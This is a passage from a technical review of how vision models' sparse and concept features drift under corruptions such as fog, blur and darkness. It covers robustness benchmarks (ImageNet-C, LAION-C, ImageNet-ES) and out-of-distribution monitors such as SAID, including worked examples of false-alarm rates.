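SAEs also differ from one training run to the next. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained top-k SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of each pair of SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, but the average cosine between matched features was only about 0.5.

Their proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, keeps every feature close to a weighted average of typical activations, which they find by clustering the data. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung traced its apparent stability to all the archetypal runs having started from the same cluster centres, rather than to this constraint. They measured the distance between dictionaries from pairs of runs on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, with 0 meaning the dictionaries were identical.

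| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | shared cluster centres | 0.243 |
| Ordinary top-k | shared cluster centres | 0.068 |

The ordinary SAE's features were the most consistent across training runs once it had the same initialization. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on a language model from different random initializations, and these runs converged more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs.

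If one frozen SAE processes both the clear and the foggy copy of a photograph, its training seed can't explain a difference in feature activations between them. But an SAE trained with another seed might split "blue feathers" into one feature for wings and another for tails, so the result for a single feature may not recur. Repeating the comparison on SAEs trained with different seeds would show whether it does.

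The seed is a bigger problem when comparing the dictionaries of two SAEs, one trained on clear photographs and the other on foggy ones. On the rabbit pictures, the random start alone produced a distance of 0.433, so a distance of 0.45 between the clear and foggy dictionaries would be almost no evidence that fog had changed anything. Sharing a starting dictionary undermined the claim about archetypal SAEs, but it would be a useful control here because it would lower this background distance to about 0.07.

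Other researchers have tried to make independent training runs agree without giving them the same starting point. Choi and colleagues train the dictionary with a separate search for each activation. Compared with the average of six SAE types, this improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for the dictionaries and 35.9% for the feature values, across vision and language models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement in the language model Gemma 2. Such methods would make a corruption test easier to repeat, but a feature that appears in every run could still fail on foggy images.

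### Features for blur, fog and darkness

Some sparse features may respond to the corruption itself. Karmacharya and colleagues plotted the feature values of clean and corrupted ImageNet images in two dimensions. At layers 4 and 7 of the ViT, the corrupted images were separate from the clean ones and clustered by type of corruption. In the final layer, they largely overlapped with the clean images.

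Blurred images could cluster together because blur suppresses every feature for fine texture, so the cluster doesn't prove that the SAE has a feature for blur. The overlap in the final layer is interesting because the feature names fitted unfamiliar images relatively poorly in later layers. One possible explanation is that the network ends up representing a corrupted photograph as an ordinary photograph of something else, much as Zhang and colleagues' bottleneck model misidentified a speckled cockatoo as an egret.

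An SAE trained on clean photographs may have no feature for heavy blur because its training data contain so little of it. The mixed training data that complicate Gao and colleagues' result would help here. One could look for features active in most blurred copies but few of the originals, then check by eye whether the images that activate them most share anything besides blur.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found sparse features in CLIP that respond to writing in images. Writing "tiger" across a photograph can make CLIP mislabel it as a tiger, and suppressing these features defended against such errors better than earlier methods. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

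Overlaid writing, like a corruption, changes the picture but not the correct label, so suppressing a "fog" feature might help in the same way. It would probably help less, because writing adds a misleading signal but leaves most of the bird visible, while fog also weakens the signal from the bird. Removing a fog feature can't restore a blue that the encoder never detected.

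## Does a good robustness score mean that the features are stable?

A robustness benchmark measures accuracy on corrupted images, not what happens inside the model. Still, for one model on one dataset, the score is a good guide to feature drift. In Zhang and colleagues' figures for Label-free CBM on ImageNet, accuracy correlates at about 0.97 with the rank correlation of the concepts across corruption types and severities. The link is weaker when comparing different datasets, concept layers or kinds of corruption, and a model can score well even if its concepts were meaningless to begin with.

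### What the scores measure

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise a classifier's results on ImageNet-C in one number, the mean corruption error (mCE). Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

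The mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7. On clean images, its error was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, which is only 55% as high, so it lost part of its lead under corruption. A second measure, the relative mCE, isolates that loss by subtracting the clean error first:

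$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

Two classifiers that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison show that robustness scores can differ even when the features are equally stable. One is zero-shot CLIP, which picks the class whose name has the text embedding closest to the image embedding. At severity 3 on ImageNet, its accuracy fell 17.6 points, from 68.3% to 50.7%. The other, the linear probe, made fewer errors but lost 23.0 points. Both classifiers use the same CLIP embeddings, so their features drifted by the same amount.

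Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that corruption robustness and stability are distinct properties, even for a model's outputs. They measured stability on ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by brightening it step by step. They count how often the model's answer changes between frames and measure how much its five likeliest classes reshuffle. Neither measure needs a label, so a model can get a perfect score by giving the same wrong answers throughout.

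### Newer benchmarks and their scores

When models trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C tested them on unfamiliar images. Models now train on web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, each at five intensities. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches, or "stickers". The model has to choose among 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and dog.

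They tested a large vision transformer (ViT-H) before and after fine-tuning it on these distortions. The model had already been trained on web images with captions and then on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 classes) | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
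| Bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model identifies objects using cues that people wouldn't use.

Li and colleagues also compared 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But models and people often made mistakes on different images. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is no more than chance and 1 means they failed on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues think the models use many cues, very likely including the background. If stickers cover a boat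 and a model recognises it from the surrounding water, the answer counts as correct, even if every feature for the boat itself has failed.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used a real camera instead of software. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lights on or off and with different sensor sensitivities (ISO), shutter speeds and lens opening sizes. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs covering 200 classes.

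| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| OpenCLIP, 87 million parameters | 94.3% | 66.3% | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| OpenCLIP, 632 million parameters | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, 90 million parameters | 93.6% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 92.2% |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

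The smaller version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, lost 28 points when the camera set the exposure automatically. The last column is somewhat optimistic because Baek and colleagues picked the best setting by its accuracy on the test pictures.

Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, which aren't always pictures that a model can classify. Some photographs taken at the best settings for the model were so bright that a person would struggle to make out the object, while some taken at the worst settings were easier for people to read. This makes it harder to use human judgements to decide whether a concept score should have fallen. A person may mark "blue feathers" as no longer visible in a photograph from which the encoder can still extract the colour.

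### Right answers from reordered concepts

Zhang and colleagues' concept bottleneck results for CIFAR-10 photographs in fog at severity 4 include many cases in which the concepts changed but the answers did not.

| | DCBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy in fog | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Images whose top concept changed | 86% | 63% | 71% |
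| Rank correlation of all concepts | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

On foggy photographs, DCBM was right 87% of the time, and its top-ranked concept changed 86% of the time. The model therefore gave the right answer with a different top concept in at least 73% of the photographs (87 + 86 − 100). Scattered blobs at severity 2 are a more extreme case, with 90% accuracy and a changed top concept in 90% of images.

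These three models don't differ in accuracy in fog, but their concepts differ a great deal in stability. Label-free CBM's concepts are more stable but not necessarily more trustworthy, because the models use different sets of concepts, and the top concept changes more easily in a set with many near-duplicates.

Accuracy can also differ between corruptions that cause equal drift. For example, it differs between severity-5 fog and scattered blobs on ImageNet, although both leave an embedding cosine of 0.75.

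| | DCBM: fog | DCBM: blobs | Label-free CBM: fog | Label-free CBM: blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top concept changed | 89% | 89% | 84% | 79% |
| Rank correlation | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 28% | 38% | 36% | 48% |

In DCBM, the top concept changed equally often under fog and blobs, but accuracy was 10 points lower in fog. In Label-free CBM, the concepts were a little more stable under blobs, which may explain part of its 12-point accuracy gap. Fog fades the entire bird, whereas blobs leave the uncovered parts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues observed more generally that corruptions of the whole picture change the predicted class most often and local obstructions change it least.

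Differences between datasets are even larger. In DCBM, a rank correlation of 0.56 corresponds to 87% accuracy for fog on CIFAR-10, but only 36% for salt-and-pepper noise at severity 3 on ImageNet. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the same amount of drift is much more likely to change the predicted class of an ImageNet photograph.

### How the final layer can ignore the reordering

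Since a CBM's linear head picks the class with the highest total of weighted concept scores, what matters is the correct class's lead over each rival. For the correct class $c$ and a rival $r$, the lead is

$$m=\sum_k (W_{c,k}-W_{r,k})\,\tilde a_k+(b_c-b_r),$$

where $\tilde a_k$ is the standardised score of concept $k$, $W$ holds the head's weights and $b$ its offsets. If corruption changes each score by $\delta_k$, the lead changes by

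$$\Delta m=\sum_k (W_{c,k}-W_{r,k})\,\delta_k .$$

The answer stays right as long as the lead over every rival remains positive. The order of the concepts appears nowhere in these formulas.

Suppose a model has to tell a blue jay from one other bird. The jay's lead is the sum of three concept scores, minus 2 for the offsets.

| | Blue feathers | Crest | Black collar | Jay's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
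| Clear photograph | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Corruption A | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Corruption B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Corruption A reverses the order of the concepts and the model still answers "blue jay", while corruption B keeps the order and the model gets the bird wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the photograph of a cockatoo that kept its label under motion blur that reordering is necessary but not sufficient for a wrong answer. Corruption B shows that reordering isn't strictly necessary, because all the scores can fall together without changing order. In practice, severe corruption nearly always reorders some concepts, so this exception matters less for reading these tables than for using concept order as a warning of wrong answers.

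The number of classes determines how much the concept scores can be reordered without changing the answer. With 10 classes, the leads depend on nine independent combinations of the scores. Label-free CBM has 138 concepts on CIFAR-10, so the scores can move in at least 129 directions without affecting the answer. If corruption moved them in a random direction, about 7% of the squared movement would affect the leads. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are up to 999 independent combinations, more than the 512 dimensions of the CLIP embedding, so the head may respond to every movement of the embedding. Similarly, much of the drift can go undetected on a benchmark with 16 classes, such as LAION-C.

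### Meaningless concepts can score well

A trained head can also compensate for concept scores that have no meaning. Suppose a model encodes all its information about an image in two hidden numbers, $p$ and $q$, and two "concepts" are arbitrary mixtures of them, $p+2q$ and $3p-q$. If the concept scores are 4 and 5, solving the two equations gives $p=2$ and $q=1$. A head can learn to undo the mixing and then classify the image from $p$ and $q$.

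The same works for an embedding $a$ of 512 numbers. Draw 512 random directions, stack them into a matrix $P$ and call the results $Pa$ concept scores. Such a matrix almost certainly has an inverse. If $W$ holds the weights of a linear probe, a head with weights $WP^{-1}$ gives

$$WP^{-1}(Pa)=Wa ,$$

which is exactly the probe's output.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that fewer directions can be enough. Suppose that all activations lie in a subspace of only $m$ dimensions, with the columns of $U$ as its axes. Then $K\ge m$ random directions allow exact recovery, even if a reversible function $\sigma$ has distorted the scores:

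$$a=U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),\qquad c=\sigma(Pa),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that aren't square. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For that case, they rely on a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that enough random projections roughly preserve the distances between points.

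Their experimental results match the theory. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. CBMs with real concept names did only marginally better than CBMs with the same number of random concepts. On the synthetic Elements images, they tested a CBM whose concept labels came from the detector Grounding DINO. It classified every image correctly with a trained head, but only 4% with the fixed rule from concepts to classes, which is barely better than guessing.

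All of these tests used clean images, but the algebra for 512 random directions holds for any image's embedding, including a foggy photograph's. A model with meaningless concepts could therefore match the linear probe on corrupted ImageNet images, where the probe beat all three CBMs.

Concepts made from random directions might not look unstable. The correction for unrelated photographs predicts a rank correlation of about 0.47 at severity 5 for directions spread evenly through the embedding space, as random ones are, and the measured value for Label-free CBM was 0.48. If that estimate is right, neither accuracy nor rank stability can distinguish named concepts from random ones, so telling them apart requires comparing the concepts with what the picture shows.

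### Do robust models contain different features?

If robust models had a recognisable kind of feature, one could look for it. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared 39 image encoders, including 16 CLIP models known to be robust, versions of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, and less robust models with the same architectures. They defined robustness by accuracy on five natural changes to ImageNet, such as new photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. None of these changes is a corruption like fog or noise.

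Many of the robust models had outlier features, a few entries of the embedding that are far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues detected them by kurtosis, which for an embedding $h$ with $d$ entries is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the entries. Entries drawn from a normal distribution give about 3. If just one of 512 entries were different from zero, the kurtosis would be 510. The robust models often scored far above 3, while the least robust ones stayed close to it. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness, and when Crabbé and colleagues gradually blended the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, the two changed together.

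The number of concepts in a model was a poorer guide to robustness. Crabbé and colleagues counted a concept from the Broden collection as present if at least one direction the classifier uses could separate images with the concept from images without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. Robust CLIP models contained more concepts than ordinary ImageNet classifiers did, but some CLIP models trained on a small set of captioned ImageNet pictures contained about as many and weren't robust. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that learning from captions increases the number of concepts, whether or not the model becomes robust.

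They suggest that outlier features and robustness both come from large and varied training data. In that case, outlier features would be a sign of good training but not the cause of robustness. Some robust models lacked such features, so their absence doesn't mean that a model isn't robust. They also note that CLIP's advantage depends on the reference data, since an evaluation that used ImageNet plus web photographs as its baseline found no model significantly more robust than the others.

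Kurtosis describes the size of unnamed entries on clean images, so it can't show whether the "blue feathers" feature keeps its meaning in fog. Outlier features might also make drift look smaller than it is, because an entry that is very large for every image adds to the common component that already inflates cosine similarity.

In OpenAI's vision transformers, the direction with the greatest influence on the classes corresponded most closely to the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Dead pixels and specks of noise look like these textures, so they could plausibly activate this direction and affect many classes at once. This is worth testing on corrupted images. It is also unknown whether outlier features distinguish the models that cope best with fog or noise.

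### Does simulated corruption stand for the real thing?

A controlled experiment by Baek and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a good robustness score means a model's answers are stable. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on matching subsets of ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. DeepAugment and AugMix are methods that use software to distort or mix training images to make a model more robust.

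| Changes to the training images, besides cropping and flipping | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Simple colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Photographs from ImageNet-ES | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of the above | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on simulated corruptions by 5.7 points and lowered it on real photographs by 1.3. The loss is small enough that it might not recur in another training run, but the gain didn't carry over to real photographs. Training on real photographs did improve accuracy on them, as might be expected, since the training photographs came from the same room and camera as the test set.

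In the same paper's table of models, a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 53.3% under automatic exposure, compared with 32.2% for the plain version. This could give the opposite impression, but the first model had also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which is probably the more important difference.

ImageNet-ES contains real changes of light and exposure, but no fog, rain or snow. It also represents darkness imperfectly, because its images were photographed from a screen, which gives off its own light and stays visible when the ceiling lights are off. With automatic exposure, switching off the lights lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 34.4% to 30.0%. The camera settings mattered far more, with accuracy ranging from 4.5% to 79.0% when the lights were on.

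*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which replaces the screen with printed pictures and uses six kinds of lighting instead of two. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) points out that printed pictures allow a more realistic test under ambient light. The successor comes closer to real darkness because a print in a dark room is dark. But a print is flat, so it can't reproduce the shadows on a real bird or fog that thickens with distance.

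There is no comparable evidence for the features, but ImageNet-ES would suit a first test because it contains many photographs of the same picture. For each test picture under each lighting condition, it has five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with different manual settings. The five automatic shots would show how often the top concept changes when nobody has deliberately changed anything, a baseline that simulated corruption doesn't provide.

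The comparison should start from a well-exposed photograph of the screen rather than from the original file, because photographing a screen changes a picture even under good conditions. At the best setting, ResNet-50 scored 6 points lower than on the originals. An analyst who compared a dark photograph with the original file would count the effect of the screen as an effect of darkness.

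## Can feature drift warn that the input has degraded?

Researchers measure feature drift by running clean and corrupted versions of a photograph through the model. A deployed camera can't do this, because in fog it has only the foggy picture. A monitor, which checks each input or prediction and raises an alarm, therefore needs something else to compare the picture with. One promising reference is the average pattern of sparse features for the class the model has just predicted. A monitor built this way does well in benchmarks, but researchers haven't compared it with a simple check of the picture's brightness and edges. On a camera that rarely operates in bad conditions, most of its alarms would probably be false.

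Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how engineers use such monitors. Hodge and colleagues want the monitors to detect problems such as blurred images from a faulty camera, worn mountings that vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. They also want designers to decide in advance what each alarm should trigger.

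### What to compare the picture with

Without the clean copy, drift is much harder to see. Suppose "blue feathers" averages 2.0 on clear photos of blue jays, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and fog lowers it by 0.5. With both copies, the fall is obvious. With only the foggy one, a score of 1.5 could just as well come from a clear photo in which a branch hides half the bird. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC for telling foggy jays from clear ones is

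$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)=\Phi(0.71)\approx 0.76,$$

where $\delta$ is the shift, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. Using more features helps. Four independent features that each shift by one standard deviation would give an AUROC of 0.92.

The spread would be larger if the reference covered all birds instead of only jays, so it makes sense to compare an image with others from its predicted class. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, did this to explain why existing detectors raised alarms. For "dolphin", they averaged the concept scores of ordinary images that the classifier labelled as dolphins. They compared new images with this profile on concepts such as "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". Concepts learned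 only to explain the classifier did not explain the detector well, so the concepts that identify a dolphin may not be the ones that show something is wrong with the picture.

The predicted class can also be wrong. If noise makes the model classify a cockatoo as an egret, the monitor compares the image's features with those of egrets. It won't raise an alarm if the features have shifted far enough to resemble a typical egret's.

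### A score from sparse features

Karmacharya and colleagues built the monitor SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection) from top-k SAEs at several layers of a frozen classifier. Before deployment, they run the training images through the classifier and the SAEs. For each class $c$ and layer $l$, they store the average value of each feature in a vector $\mu_{c,l}$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 2,048 features per SAE, this takes about two million numbers per layer.

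When a new image arrives, the classifier first predicts a class $\hat c$. Each SAE then turns the activation at its layer into a list of feature values $z_l$, and the monitor computes the cosine similarity with the stored average for that class:

$$s_l=\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,l}\|}.$$

The final score is the average over the set of layers $L$,

$$S=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}s_l ,$$

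and the monitor raises an alarm if $S$ falls below a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose a model has one layer with four features, for blue feathers, crest, branch and haze, and their average values for blue jays are (3, 2, 1, 0). A clear photo with values (4, 2, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with this average. A foggy copy with values (1, 2, 0, 2) has a similarity of 0.62, so a detector that flags anything below 0.8 would flag the foggy copy.

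But if fog halved every value in the clear photo, giving (2, 1, 0, 0), the cosine would still be 0.96. The monitor responds only to the mix of features, so it would miss a corruption that weakens them all equally. Cosine similarity still worked best among the measures that Karmacharya and colleagues tried, and they suggest that the pattern of active features may matter more than their strength.

SAID had a higher average AUROC than seven established detectors on two ImageNet classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, and its lead was larger on the ViT. This was true for images with unfamiliar content and for images of familiar classes that look different from the training photographs. The second group includes artistic renditions as well as fog, blur and noise, so its average doesn't measure the detection of those corruptions alone.

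The averages for unfamiliar content show how much the detectors differ. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

| Detector | ViT: AUROC | ViT: missed | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 92.4% | 26.4% | 89.6% | 30.5% |
| VIM | 89.3% | 36.0% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
| SHE | 88.9% | 33.9% | 87.5% | 42.7% |
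| KNN | 87.4% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 34.1% |

SAID's advantage is clear on the ViT, but on ResNet-50 it is tiny, and VIM missed slightly fewer images there. The averages also include easy cases such as handwritten digits, which SAID detected on the ViT with an AUROC of 98.6%. On the hardest dataset, whose images resemble ImageNet's more closely, its AUROC was 72.6%.

### Why corruption shows up in earlier layers

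Using earlier layers along with the final one raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset. When Karmacharya and colleagues scored each ViT layer separately, ImageNet-C images were easier to detect in earlier layers than in the final one. This fits their plots of earlier layers, where corrupted images form separate clusters.

The layer that raises an alarm does not reliably show what is wrong with the input. An alarm from an early layer does not necessarily mean a dirty lens, and one from the final layer does not necessarily mean an unknown object. In two of the datasets, the pattern is reversed: close-up photographs of textures have unfamiliar content but are easiest to detect in early layers, while artistic renditions of familiar classes are easiest to detect in the final layer.

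Uselis and Oh found that linear probes on earlier layers often hold up better under corruption. Their finding is compatible with this result if the corruption moves the activation in a direction that the probe ignores. A layer could then show the corruption more clearly and still support more accurate predictions.

Suppose an early layer outputs only two numbers. The first is positive for jays and negative for crows, and the second measures graininess. A clear jay is at (2, 0), and sensor noise moves it to (2, 5). A probe that uses the first number still classifies the image as a jay, while a monitor that checks the second detects the noise. Now suppose the final layer has discarded graininess and the noise moves the jay to (−2, 0), where clear crows lie. The probe misclassifies the jay as a crow, and the monitor misses the noise because that position is normal for a clear crow.

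In Uselis and Oh's experiments, corruption moved activations less in intermediate layers than in the last layer, but a small movement can still be easy to detect if clean images hardly vary in that direction. For example, if a graininess feature is almost always between 0 and 0.1 on clean images, a value of 0.5 stands out, even though it adds little to the total distance between the clean and corrupted activations.

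This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two findings come from different datasets. An analyst could test it by measuring detection and probe accuracy on the same layers, then removing the directions the probe uses and checking whether the monitor still works.

SAID gives all layers equal weight, which avoids having to choose one. Some other weightings worked better for particular kinds of change, but choosing among them requires knowing in advance which kinds will appear in the camera's images.

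### Monitors that miss reordered concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) already produces a list of named scores, so the cheapest monitor would track a summary of that list. Two common summaries are its norm, or overall size, and its entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread. For positive scores $p_k$ that sum to 1, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

Zhang and colleagues found that neither the entropy nor the Euclidean norm of the concept scores would reveal the damage in DCBM, the model that passes its concept scores through a softmax. Even at severity 5 on ImageNet, the entropy changed by less than 0.001 and the norm by less than 0.1%, although the top concept nearly always changed.

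There are two reasons for this. First, the scores are all close to 1/2048, so even a change that matters to the linear head has little effect on a total over 2,048 concepts. Second, neither summary depends on which concept has which score. If "crest" and "lamp" swap values, the norm and entropy stay exactly the same, with or without a softmax.

Standardising the scores first would remove the problem of scale, but it wouldn't make every failure look abnormal. In the cockatoo example, the top concept's score fell from 4.4 standard deviations above its average to 1.6, so a monitor that flags extreme values would be less likely to flag the corrupted image than the clean one.

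A rank monitor could store the average concept ranking for each class and raise an alarm when a picture's ranking correlates poorly with that of its predicted class. No one seems to have published a test of this. Zhang and colleagues' rank correlations compare each picture with its own clean copy, so they can't show how well the monitor would work.

Ordinary variation between images could easily hide mild corruption. In light fog, Label-free CBM's concept ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with its ranking for the clean copy. If the rankings for two clear photographs of different cockatoos typically correlate at only 0.7, a monitor can't treat 0.78 as a sign of fog. A monitor that tracks only rank would also miss a corruption that lowers all the scores without changing their order, but one that tracks the size of the scores might detect it.

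### Alarms over a window of images

Fog usually lasts longer than one picture, so a monitor can collect several images before deciding. Averaging a feature over $N$ independent images shrinks its random variation by a factor of $\sqrt N$, and the earlier formula becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt N}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

A shift of half a standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.64 for one image, 0.92 for 16 and 0.998 for 64.

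Successive video frames are strongly correlated, so the real gain would be smaller. Sixty-four frames of the same bird provide little more information about the weather than one frame does. Correlated frames also make false alarms more likely, because a window filled with one unusual but clear scene also differs from the training data.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared single-image and window-based alarms on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on others that share some of its classes. With ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 98.2% on the original collection to 84.4% on one of the others. The alarms used activations from just before the classification layer, not named features.

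Six detectors that judge one image at a time reached AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77 on this change. Almansour and Tonguz's window-based alarms used statistical tests to compare groups of 16, 32 or 64 images with reference data. The tests generally detected the change more often with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test was already highly reliable with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance did poorly on small windows.

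These detection rates count only windows from the new collection. A test that raised an alarm for every window would score 100%, so we also need the false alarm rate on ordinary windows to judge whether a test is useful. The two collections also differ in location, camera and composition. The results are therefore some evidence that windows can help, but we can't tell from them how many foggy images a monitor would need.

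The delay depends on how often the camera takes images. A video camera recording 30 frames a second fills a window of 64 images in about two seconds, but a drone taking a photograph every two seconds needs more than two minutes. Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their measurements because it varies so much between applications. A window is also poor at detecting isolated faults. If one frame in a hundred is damaged, the other images in the window will mostly hide it.

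### How many alarms are true?

A monitor that performs well in a benchmark can still produce mostly false alarms, because benchmarks contain a much larger share of abnormal images than a typical camera sees. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, 1% of them corrupted, and a monitor catches 70% of the corrupted pictures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It would raise 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones. These rates are close to SAID's average result for unfamiliar content on the ViT, where it caught about 74% with the same false alarm rate.

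The monitor catches 70 of the 100 corrupted pictures. It also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 good ones, so only about one alarm in eight is true. More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the pictures is corrupted, the monitor catches a share $t$ of them, and its false alarm rate is $f$, then the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The same monitor does much better when corruption is common:

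| Corrupted pictures | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 50% | 3,500 | 250 | 93% |

If 1% of pictures were corrupted and the monitor still caught 70% of them, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7% before half the alarms were true. In practice, the stricter threshold needed to lower that rate would also catch fewer corrupted pictures.

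Whether 495 false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If the camera only takes another picture, false alarms do little harm. If each one stops a vehicle or calls a person, people will probably switch the monitor off.

### Should the alarm be about the picture or the answer?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, not unusual inputs. Models often handle unusual images correctly and sometimes fail on ordinary ones. Brightness and fog also increase gradually, so it is unclear when an image becomes unusual, whereas a prediction for a labelled test image is either right or wrong.

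In one of their examples, a classifier was right on 93.7% of small CIFAR-10 photographs and on 80.4% after moderate brightening. At those rates, it would make 63 errors on 1,000 originals and 196 on their brightened copies. A detector that flagged every brightened copy and no originals would have an AUROC of 100% for detecting brightened images. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but 804 of its 1,000 alarms would be for images the classifier got right.

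Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unusual inputs for 27 datasets and two networks. When the unusual inputs came from unfamiliar classes, which the model always gets wrong, the detectors still missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests because they raised no alarm for errors on ordinary images. On blurred, brightened or pixelated images, they missed more errors, and many of their alarms were for correct predictions. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were judged on finding unusual inputs or finding errors.

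They suggest leaving training images that the model gets wrong out of a monitor's reference data, a small improvement that might carry over to SAID. For a monitor that draws boxes around normal activations, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. SAID averages all the training images of each class, including any the classifier gets wrong, but it would probably benefit less because a few outliers can greatly enlarge a box but barely move an average.

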